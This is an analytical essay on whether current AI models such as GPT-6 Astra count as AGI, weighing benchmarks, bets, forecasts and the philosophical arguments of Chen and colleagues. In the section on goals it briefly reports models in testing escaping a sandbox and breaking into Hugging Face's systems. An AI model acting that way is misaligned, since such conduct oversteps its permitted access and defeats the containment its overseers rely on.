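ARC Prize has been fairly consistent. It never claimed that passing any version of its test would be enough to show AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and that ARC Prize gave its warning about near-perfect scores when it launched version 3, before any system had come close to one. The tests have changed, but ARC Prize still defines AGI in much the same way, as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet and colleagues also described version 3 in January 2026, when the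 best score on version 2 was still 54%. The timing of version 2 is weaker evidence of consistency, because it came out after o3 had nearly solved version 1, although ARC Prize had started work on version 2 before then.

The results surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need far more actions than people to work out the rules, even once they could finish the games. Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the median person who completed the level. So Astra has the ability the test was built to detect, at least in games with fixed rules and clear goals. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, said that the test measures "a very specific part of AGI" and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

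The goalposts may really be about to move. ARC was persuasive because ordinary people could solve its tasks and AI couldn't. In December 2024 Chollet proposed a stopping point, saying that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. After Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, and open-ended innovation. Few ordinary people can do either. We could learn a lot about where AI is heading from a test of those abilities, but a system that failed it might still learn new skills as well as most people do. ARC Prize also hadn't settled on a successor when Astra passed version 3, so version 4 will lack the advantage that version 3 had.

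### Ten tasks and a bet

Writing criteria down years ahead makes it much easier to notice when someone changes them. On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and the two agree that doing eight of them would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

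Marcus and Brundage describe the list as four tasks for ordinary adults, two for experts and four at the limits of human ability. In the order they give, that means:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the plot; do much the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
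- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- **The limits of human ability:** write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help; turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges will decide the bet. The rules exclude ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task, using perhaps $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on robotics.

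The pass mark is eight of the ten tasks, but the first two groups contain only six. A system that could do everything on the list that an ordinary adult or an expert can do would therefore still fail. It would need two more tasks from the group that includes Nobel-calibre discoveries. Hardly any human could pass. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, badly misdescribes the bet by presenting the whole list, including the Oscar-calibre screenplay, as an illustration of what a well-educated adult can do.

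Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. The consultancy says he helped develop a definition of AGI, then shifted the debate to the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence, after Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. The dates don't support that sequence. Marcus published the tasks in December 2024, and the definition, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, came out in October 2025. But Forrester is right that the tasks demand much more than the definition does. A system could meet the definition and still lose the bet, so Marcus needs to say which one settles whether AGI has arrived.

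On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This soon looked too pessimistic for the mathematical task. The AGI Society reports that days later OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra then put it into formal language and verified it. A clarification to the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers, from different areas of mathematics. This was only one proof, but it was harder than almost anything the judges would choose.

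The bet also shows how much forecasts depend on the pass mark. Brundage stood to lose ten times as much as Marcus, so he needed about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. In early 2025 the 54 forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. The site's forecast that AI would do more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030 stood at 96%, so these forecasters weren't sceptical about AI in general.

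### Older tests and a newer model

Another way to avoid inventing criteria after the event is to collect the ones that researchers proposed long ago. The AGI Society did this for Astra in September 2026, after Huang and Brockman had made their announcements. Its table compares Astra's results with tests that include the Turing test, Nilsson's employment test and these:

- The Lovelace Test asks whether a machine can create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it.
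- Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee.
- The Robot Student Test requires a machine to enrol at a university and earn a degree.

All of these are older than Astra, so nobody can have designed them to exclude Astra. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, however, the table lists only "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier models. The AGI Society adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed abilities. The existing scores vary widely. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test for AI agents.

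The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. The proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from a more capable model than Astra, so it is evidence about OpenAI's research but isn't Astra's achievement. The models that passed the Turing test were GPT-4.5, LLaMa 3.1 and GPT-5, so the same caution applies there.

The old tests predate large language models, but they set different requirements. Unlike the Turing test, for example, the Coffee Test requires a body. Nobody said decades ago how many of these tests a system would have to pass, so people can easily choose the ones that suit their position.

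### Has the bar come down?

Some good evidence supports the complaint that companies have lowered the bar for AGI. By 2025, OpenAI's public definition, as Fortune described it, was easier to meet than the one in its Charter.

Roytburg reports that Huang said on a podcast in March 2026 that AGI had arrived, defining it as the ability to create a $1 billion company. Huang's announcement in September didn't mention that test. An analyst told Roytburg that the idea is "a hypothetical" until someone builds such a company with an AI model, or an AI agent builds one alone. Huang dropped his test before any machine had passed it, unlike critics in the AI effect, who drop a test after a machine passes it.

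Forrester did better on timing, publishing its criteria in August 2025, 13 months before Astra met the lowest of the four stages, "competent AGI". But a system at that stage only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision, whereas Forrester defines AGI as software that acts autonomously across domains. By calling a supervised, single-domain system AGI, Forrester has also lowered the bar.

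The historical part of the complaint is weaker, because people defined AGI in several incompatible ways from the start, and some of the early definitions were about work. Gubrud's original 1997 definition was about replacing people in industrial and military operations, and in 2005 Nilsson proposed counting jobs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues nevertheless treat economic definitions as a recent departure from an older idea about flexible thinking. They also cite Legg and Hutter's formula as an original standard, with robustness at its core, but the formula has no pass mark, so nobody can say that a current model falls below it. OpenAI and Huang are easier to criticise, because each had named a standard and then used an easier one or none.

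### From a distance, the definitions looked alike

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has pointed out that a vague target can seem precise until you get close to it. A driver 300 miles away can say "London by six" and be understood, but once the car reaches the outer suburbs, it matters whether "London" means the ring road or Trafalgar Square. In 2005 a forecaster could predict AGI for the middle of the century without choosing between Gubrud's definition and Nilsson's, because a difference of ten years would have been small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast. Now that systems satisfy some definitions and clearly fail others, a difference of ten years accounts for most of the disagreement between forecasts.

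Unclear definitions of AGI also make old forecasts hard to grade. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" in 2025 as "mostly false", but notes that the uneven abilities of AI systems make it difficult to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin was ready to bet up to $100,000 that one particular project would produce AGI by the end of 2025, and defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as Taelin. This prediction could simply be graded "false" because the definition, though eccentric, was specific.

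Metaculus tries to get round the problem by spelling out what would count. It opened two AGI questions in 2020. The first asks when a single system will be "weakly general", which requires it to:

- pass a text-based Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition;
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to;
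- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The question about full AGI replaces these with harder requirements:

- a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine;
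- assembling a complicated model car, given suitable robot hands and the printed instructions;
- at least 75% on every subject and 90% on average in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects;
- at least 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test.

These criteria are exact, but a system has to meet all of them, so each date depends on whichever requirement is met last. A model could prove famous theorems and still leave the full question open because it hadn't built the car. Language models learn from a large part of the public internet, which contains many old SAT papers, so the weak question's limit on training data could rule out a model that is excellent at the mathematics. Jones and Bergen's games don't settle the full question's Turing requirement, because they lasted 15 minutes and the requirement is two hours.

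Surveys have shown how sensitive forecast dates are to wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. Both questions were about what would be possible, whether or not employers adopted it. If machines can do every task, they can do the tasks that make up every job, so the dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Both dates had also shifted within a year, from 2060 and 2164 in a similar 2022 survey.

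Perhaps "task" makes people think of something small and well defined, such as translating a page, while "occupation" makes them think of all the judgment and messy work in a job like surgery or plumbing. Whatever the reason, people can cite the same survey to claim that experts expect human-level AI by mid-century or that they don't expect it until next century.

People also mix up ability and employment in informal forecasts. A 2026 comment thread, *Define AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work*, starts from a forecast that gives clearly defined AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. One commenter responds by offering a bet on whether employment in knowledge-based fields will fall by 5% by the end of that year. AI could meet the definition by then and the forecaster could still lose the bet, because companies may take years to reorganise around a technology that already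 works.

In a survey of 475 people, mostly academic researchers, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method and gave no date, although people often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far away. Someone who expected a new idea to produce AGI in 2028 could still have been among the 76%. It's also unclear whether a 2026 agent, with long reasoning and an elaborate harness, is a scaled-up version of the approaches of early 2025 or something new.

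Recent forecasts by well-informed people look inconsistent because they predict different things. On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "Minimal AGI" a better than even chance, provisionally 65%, of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do.

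Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of the same company, expects AGI within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). He defines AGI more strictly than Legg does, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As one test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Very few physicists could have done that, so a system could meet Legg's standard years before it passed this test.

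In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. That is more than a decade after Legg's date, but both forecasts could be right. Machines might match typical people at cognitive tasks in 2027 and not take over every job, including physical ones, until 2040.

Financial markets offer a forecast of AI's economic effects that doesn't depend on a definition of AGI. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that if investors expected AI to speed up economic growth dramatically, real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, and Halperin thinks this is partly because of spending on data centres. They are still far below the roughly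 10% that the boldest growth forecasts imply, and Astra's release raised them little. Halperin also cites a paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term Treasury yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases. Investors don't seem to expect explosive growth soon, and they could be right even if AGI had already arrived by one of the easier definitions.

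## What is the case that current models are already AGI, and how do critics answer it?

The most careful argument that AGI has arrived appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) judged language models by the standards people use to judge one another and concluded that the models of the time already had general intelligence. The four work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science.

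### The argument, premise by premise

Johnson summarises the essay, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a news site for philosophers, quotes many of its key passages. Set out as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. Humans have general intelligence. That includes individual people, not just humanity as a whole.
2. If no individual person meets a standard, general intelligence can't require it.
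3. General intelligence therefore doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field or superintelligence. It doesn't require a human-like mind either. It requires enough breadth, meaning ability in many domains, and enough depth, meaning strong performance within them. Clear cases, such as people, show roughly how much is enough.
4. People infer one another's intelligence from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. The same method is fair for machines.
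5. The evidence comes in three levels, and current models meet the first two.
6. General intelligence is the best explanation of that evidence.

The conclusion is that current LLMs have general intelligence. The sixth premise is mostly implicit. Chen and colleagues write that no single test is definitive but that "evidence accumulates", much as a doctor becomes more confident in a diagnosis with each symptom that fits.

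The lowest of the three levels covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level covers gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level covers revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues add that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for models. That is hard to deny, since we don't expect olympiad-level results from people before considering them generally intelligent.

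The argument seems to depend mostly on premise 2, but that premise rules out only some of the requirements that critics propose. No person is infallible or an expert in everything, so it's unfair to demand either of a machine. But every person has a body, nearly everyone pursues goals of their own, and small children learn words from a handful of examples. Critics who require these things are asking only for what humans have. Chen and colleagues therefore need a separate argument against each of these requirements, and many of their critics attack those arguments.

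A few critics question premise 1 itself. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, doubts that Alan Turing would have accepted it, as Chen and colleagues suppose he would. Turing had an exact notion of a universal computer, one that can do whatever any other computer can, but there's no sign that he thought of intelligence as universal in that way. His 1950 paper asks whether machines can think, and hardly uses the word "intelligence" after the title. *Turing cycles*, a short blog post, objects that human-level intelligence is "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so a model may have it in one sense and lack it in another. Chen and colleagues could accept that and still say that people have most of these abilities, but they would then have to say how many of them a machine needs.

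### Two looser versions

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that the first ChatGPT and its rivals would one day count as the first true AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run many kinds of program. They considered the models general in five ways: the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the kinds of data they handled (such as text and images), the languages they used, and their "instructability". An instructable model can try any task that is described in the prompt or shown there through a few examples, whereas earlier AI systems could do only what engineers had trained them to do.

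They admitted that the models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. Gary Marcus rejected the claim about a week later in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. The 2023 argument was mainly about the breadth of the models' abilities. By 2026 models were solving problems that stump most mathematics graduates, so Chen and colleagues could also argue from depth.

Later in February 2026, *AGI is Here*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made a more personal case for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. In it, Gordon lists what he would have expected in 2018 that an AGI could do: reason about new things, make plans, achieve goals, including intermediate goals it had set itself, and be flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". He considers only the last of these open to serious dispute, because the models can't make a peanut butter sandwich, and he blames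 their harnesses for that more than the models. He calls these systems "minimum viable AGI", meaning AI just general enough to count as AGI. They still lack robot bodies, full perception and the ability to keep learning.

The fourth criterion is weak because attempting a task is much easier than doing it well. Gordon also wrote the list in 2026, so it constrains him less than a list published in 2018 would have. He told commenters that he hadn't meant the argument to be rigorous. One replied that the previous year's models had become confused as soon as they left familiar areas such as coding, and bet that Opus 4.6 would also prove too weak outside code and mathematics.

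Another commenter proposed a much stricter rule, under which an AGI must beat half of human participants at every task anyone can define. Premise 2 is a good answer to this. If abilities were independent, a person would have a one in two chance of beating the median at each task, and about a one in a million chance ($1/2^{20}$) of doing so at all twenty of twenty tasks. Real abilities tend to go together, so more people than that would pass, but almost everyone would fail if the list were long enough. The same commenter also proposed a better rule, which most people would pass, under which a system is narrow if it can't do some computer task that a typical person can do.

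### The announcements of September 2026

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that at the launch of Astra on September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, he said AGI had come in bits and pieces and not in one big moment, as he had once predicted. He thought the start of the AGI era could be "computer use", in which a model works through spreadsheets, forms and web pages as a person would.

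Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe had built OpenAI's data centre there. Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February. According to Forrester, Marcus answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Fortune (2026) reports that even the $1 billion test Huang had used in March came from his interviewer, Lex Fridman.

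Neither man gave a test for AGI in September. The Next Web says that Brockman defined it as "generally smarter than humans", and wrongly attributes that definition to OpenAI's Charter. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked what that phrase could mean: "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by, but that is a better reason to withhold judgment than to conclude that it isn't AGI.

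In the same article, Toby Walsh said he was confident Astra would fail at "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". ARC Prize, whose test produced the most quoted score, saw "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

The announcements added no new argument to the one in *Nature*; only the model had changed since February. Several objections to Chen and colleagues depend on what models could do when the critics wrote, so they need checking against newer results. The more philosophical objections would apply to any language model, however capable.

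### Behaviour and mechanism

In a 1964 experiment, researchers trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons then sorted pictures they had never seen. In a shorter reply that *Nature* also published, Quattrociocchi and colleagues use this experiment to caution against premise 4. They argue that a creature can give the right answers without having the abilities a person would use to reach them.

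They offer a similar example with language models. In a study of how people and models rate the reliability of news sources, both often reached the same verdicts, but comparing only the verdicts would have missed a difference in how they handled uncertainty. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge. The models tended to give confident verdicts anyway, even when the input included a warning that the matter was uncertain.

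The flaw is real, but the researchers found it by looking at more behaviour, including confidence and stated reasons as well as final answers. The pigeons, too, would soon fail if someone changed the task. Mechanism matters here because it helps predict what a system will do in untried cases, and one way to find out is to try more of them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig object to critics who say that a system must both pass the test and work in a particular way. They argue that if passing isn't enough, the test is bad and needs fixing.

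Marcus has argued for years that AI needs machinery for manipulating symbols, as ordinary computer programs and logicians do. When ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, it found that Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games as logical statements, in a compact notation it had made up while playing. A typical plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where the numbers stand for coloured parts of a mechanism. According to gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that it was "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build symbolic models of this kind. He still doesn't think Astra is AGI, but critics whose objection was that AI couldn't manipulate symbols now need a different one for Astra.

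The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a purer version of the argument in a comment at Daily Nous. A giant look-up table that listed a good reply to every possible conversation would behave exactly like an intelligent person, he argues, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He concludes that intelligence requires more than producing the right output.

This is right as a point about definitions, but it doesn't show that output is poor evidence about machines that someone can build. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering every possible 100-token conversation would need $50{,}000^{100}$ entries, or about $10^{470}$. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. A language model fits in a data centre, so it must work out most of its answers by some method that covers many cases at once, which is much closer to what people mean by intelligence. Maudlin replies that the argument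 never depended on the table's size, and that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. But this reply assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the claim in dispute.

Maudlin's argument about evidence is stronger. A shopper can recognise an apple at a glance, but not if people have filled the shop with convincing fakes. Engineers built language models to produce human-sounding text, so a fluent answer from a model is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a stranger. The sensible response is to use harder and less familiar tests rather than refuse to count any test as evidence.

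### Only one black box

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as the same kind of black box, a system that can be studied only through its inputs and outputs. Vannacci argues that nobody fully understands how the human mind produces intelligent behaviour, so there is no rival explanation for it, whereas engineers know that LLMs work through statistical training to predict tokens. In Vannacci's view, this mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do without appealing to understanding or intelligence. On this view, anyone claiming that a system is AGI would have to show that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

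No machine could meet that standard, because a machine's mechanism accounts for all of its behaviour, yet Vannacci accepts that AGI is possible in principle. By the same rule, human intelligence would become an unnecessary hypothesis if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. A description of a system's mechanism and a description of its abilities can both be true. The chess program Stockfish plays excellent chess even though its code accounts for every move it makes.

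"It predicts tokens" also describes only what the training rewards, not how the trained network finds its answers. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for having surviving offspring, but that doesn't explain how a person does long division. Bergen, one of the four who wrote the *Nature* essay, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

Vannacci's letter is right that if a pupil has seen the exam answers in advance, memory is enough to explain a good mark. Language models are trained on much of the internet, so memory could also explain their success on tests that resemble published material, though not on problems that nobody had solved.

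Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, also calls this case circular. Engineers built language models to give the outward signs of thought, he argues, so finding those signs proves nothing. This is a good argument against using the Turing test, where the aim is to sound human. It is much weaker when someone can check the answer independently. Salvaggio points out that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can.

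### Is understanding more than output?

Salvaggio doesn't extend that concession to other kinds of work. He thinks a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but that saying it actually does goes too far. He also asks how a system could write about police brutality as if it had felt "a baton in its back".

The best-known argument of this type is John Searle's Chinese room. Someone who reads no Chinese sits in a room with a huge rulebook. When notes in Chinese come in, the person looks up which symbols to send back. Readers outside think they are corresponding with a fluent speaker, but the person understands none of the messages. Searle concluded that following rules for manipulating symbols, which is all a computer does, isn't enough for understanding.

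This conflicts with how Chen and colleagues answer the objection that LLMs have no model of the world. In a passage quoted by Ali Hasan in a comment at Daily Nous, they say that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By that standard, if a model can sensibly answer what happens to a glass of water turned upside down in orbit, that counts as evidence of a world model. Hasan objects that this simply assumes Searle was wrong.

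It does, but Chen and colleagues can reply that "understanding" has two meanings. One is the ability to explain, apply and extend what one has learned, including in unfamiliar cases. Teachers test for this, and a model can pass or fail. The other is the inner experience of understanding, which the person in the room lacks for Chinese. If AGI required that experience, nobody could tell whether a machine was AGI without first settling whether it was conscious. Salvaggio's point about the baton is also about experience. It's a good reason not to trust a model's account of how a beating feels, but it doesn't show that the model lacks intelligence, since many intelligent people have never been beaten either.

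### No goals of its own

Chen and colleagues concede that LLMs don't form independent goals or start work unprompted. Even coding agents usually wait for a user to give them a task. But the researchers argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers correctly whenever someone asks and otherwise does nothing.

Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, considers this much too hasty. He suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in new situations, and pursue them adaptively, none of which an oracle does. Quattrociocchi and colleagues likewise fault current systems for lacking persistent goals and for depending on people to set tasks and correct the results.

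This depends partly on which goals the critic means. A new employee doesn't choose the company's aims, but she has to work out for herself that she needs last year's figures before she can write the report. Setting intermediate goals like that is clearly part of intelligence, and by late 2026 models could do it. ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" among the four abilities that ARC-AGI-3 measures, and Astra nearly completed that test. The comparison with an oracle also no longer fits well. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Those models weren't just waiting for questions, even if all their actions served a task that someone had set.

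Current models still lack the first kind of goal, which a person would keep for years without anyone assigning it. Whether this matters depends on the definition of AGI, since OpenAI's Charter requires autonomy and the Google DeepMind levels don't. Most employers would probably welcome workers with no ambitions of their own, but would still want them to notice problems that nobody had told them to look for.

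### No body

Chen and colleagues argue that requiring intelligence to have a body is a bias people apply only to AI. People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Johnson adds their example of the octopus, which controls its eight arms independently. Humans can't do that, but nobody considers them less intelligent as a result.

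Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, pointed out that the essay's complaint of bias towards humans is inconsistent with its own informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body, so a critic who mentions them is only applying the definition. Conner adds that Hawking had a body all his life, and that the serious version of the objection was always that general intelligence needs feedback from an environment, so that a system can act, see what happens and adjust.

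A bare model gets no such feedback, but an agent does when it edits a program, runs it and reads the error message. A model in a harness can therefore meet Conner's requirement, with a computer as its environment. Story's objection is harder to answer. The simplest answer is to limit the claim explicitly to non-physical tasks, as the DeepMind levels do. A model then wouldn't need to make sandwiches, but it would still need to understand space and objects, because seeing from a photograph that a table won't fit through a door is a mental task.

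### Recombination and new mathematics

The phrase "stochastic parrot" expresses the suspicion that language models only rearrange what they have read. Chen and colleagues answered it by pointing to new problems that models had solved. Their examples included unpublished mathematics problems, according to Mindplex's *Turing’s Ghost in the Machine* (2026). By early 2026 models had also proved several open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues cited Terence Tao and other mathematicians for the view that these proofs mostly came from searching through and recombining existing techniques. They added that some Erdős problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them, not because they were deep.

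That was a reasonable position when they took it, but models have since solved harder problems. By July, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open since the 1970s. The conjecture says that any network in which no single link holds two parts together has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. The Navier–Stokes solution followed in September. In November, Alpöge used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

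The Riemann hypothesis had not been neglected. For over a century it was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and generations of very good mathematicians had failed to prove it. The charge of recombination is harder to refute because it is so flexible, but human proofs also combine existing techniques. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by joining areas of mathematics that others had developed, and people rightly called it a work of genius. If recombination can prove the Riemann hypothesis, calling a method recombination doesn't identify a limit on what it can achieve.

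The games in ARC-AGI-3 provide evidence from outside mathematics. In one experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, handle combat and predict the patrols, then used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. It can't have copied these programs from a guide to the game.

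A narrower objection remains, which is that results in mathematics and games are easy to check. A checker rejects a wrong proof, and a level ends when the player wins, so a system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Quattrociocchi and colleagues asked for new strategies that work across domains, and success on these tasks doesn't establish that a model can calm an angry customer or decide which of two honest witnesses has misremembered. Alpöge's expertise may also have mattered a good deal in choosing what to try. These objections limit what can be concluded from the evidence, but they no longer support the claim that models can't produce anything new.

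### Can strengths make up for gaps?

In most of these replies, Chen and colleagues take something that a critic says models lack and point to a person, or an imaginary being, who lacks it too and is still intelligent. They compare models' confident falsehoods to people's false memories, and they answer the objection that models need vast amounts of data to learn by noting that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, argues the same way about memory, comparing LLMs to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who can't form lasting new memories and whom nobody would call unintelligent for that reason.

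Elisa Freschi replies on the same site that models make different kinds of mistakes from people, and another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can usually tell which of her answers might be wrong. A colleague who is sometimes wrong but knows when to check is much easier to work with than one who is wrong just as often but always sounds certain. The chess example assumes that only the final skill counts, which François Chollet would dispute.

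Taking the gaps one at a time raises a larger problem. Hawking could barely move, but he had goals, a lifetime of memories and a good sense of what he didn't know. A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome struggles to form new memories, but has a body and learned about the world by living in it. These cases show that a person can lack any one of several things and still be generally intelligent, but not that a system can lack all of them at once.

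Chen and colleagues can answer that models make up for this weakness with other abilities, since they combine olympiad-level mathematics, fluent Portuguese and software debugging in a way no patient with amnesia does. The argument therefore depends mainly on the word "enough" in premise 3 and on the assumption that strengths pooled across many domains can offset particular weaknesses. Chen and colleagues admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but this assumption affects the result far more than the exact threshold does.

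In an invented example, a person scores at the 50th percentile of adults on each of five abilities. A model scores at the 99th percentile on two of them, the 90th on a third, the 10th on the fourth and the 2nd on the fifth.

| Rule | Person | Model | Which is ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five scores | 50 | 60 | The model |
| Number of abilities at or above the median | 5 | 3 | The person |
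| Lowest score | 50 | 2 | The person |

The choice of rule matters less with people, because someone who has one human ability usually has the others. Someone who wins a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly follow a film, remember what happened on Tuesday and learn to use an unfamiliar coffee machine, so we don't test for these things. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who were arguing that models are already AGI, made the same point about professional exams: we can infer a range of related abilities when a person passes one, but not when a model does. This also weakens the claim that models have supplied more evidence than we ask of people, because although we have more test results for models, each result supports fewer conclusions.

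Walsh's eight-year-old is therefore a fair challenge even if the task Astra fails is trivial. One silly mistake proves little, since people often fall for optical illusions and trick questions. A lasting inability to do something almost everyone can do matters more, especially if other abilities depend on it. An average treats an accountant's inability to draw the same as an inability to remember a client's instructions from one week to the next, even though only the second spoils much of the accountant's other work, however good their arithmetic is.

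## How is an AI compared with a typical adult?

Researchers have to test adults before they can place a model at the 50th percentile of adults. The adults' results form the human baseline, which can change a lot depending on who takes the test and under what conditions. A model can therefore move from below human level to above it while its own score stays the same.

### Which people, and under what conditions

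The word "human" covers very different groups. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for games and visual puzzles, takes its human scores from four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | The people | The figure that stands for "human" |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public, ten per game | Median number of actions among those who completed the level |
| AI GameStore | 106 people from Prolific, with a mean age of 39 | Median score among those who played the game |
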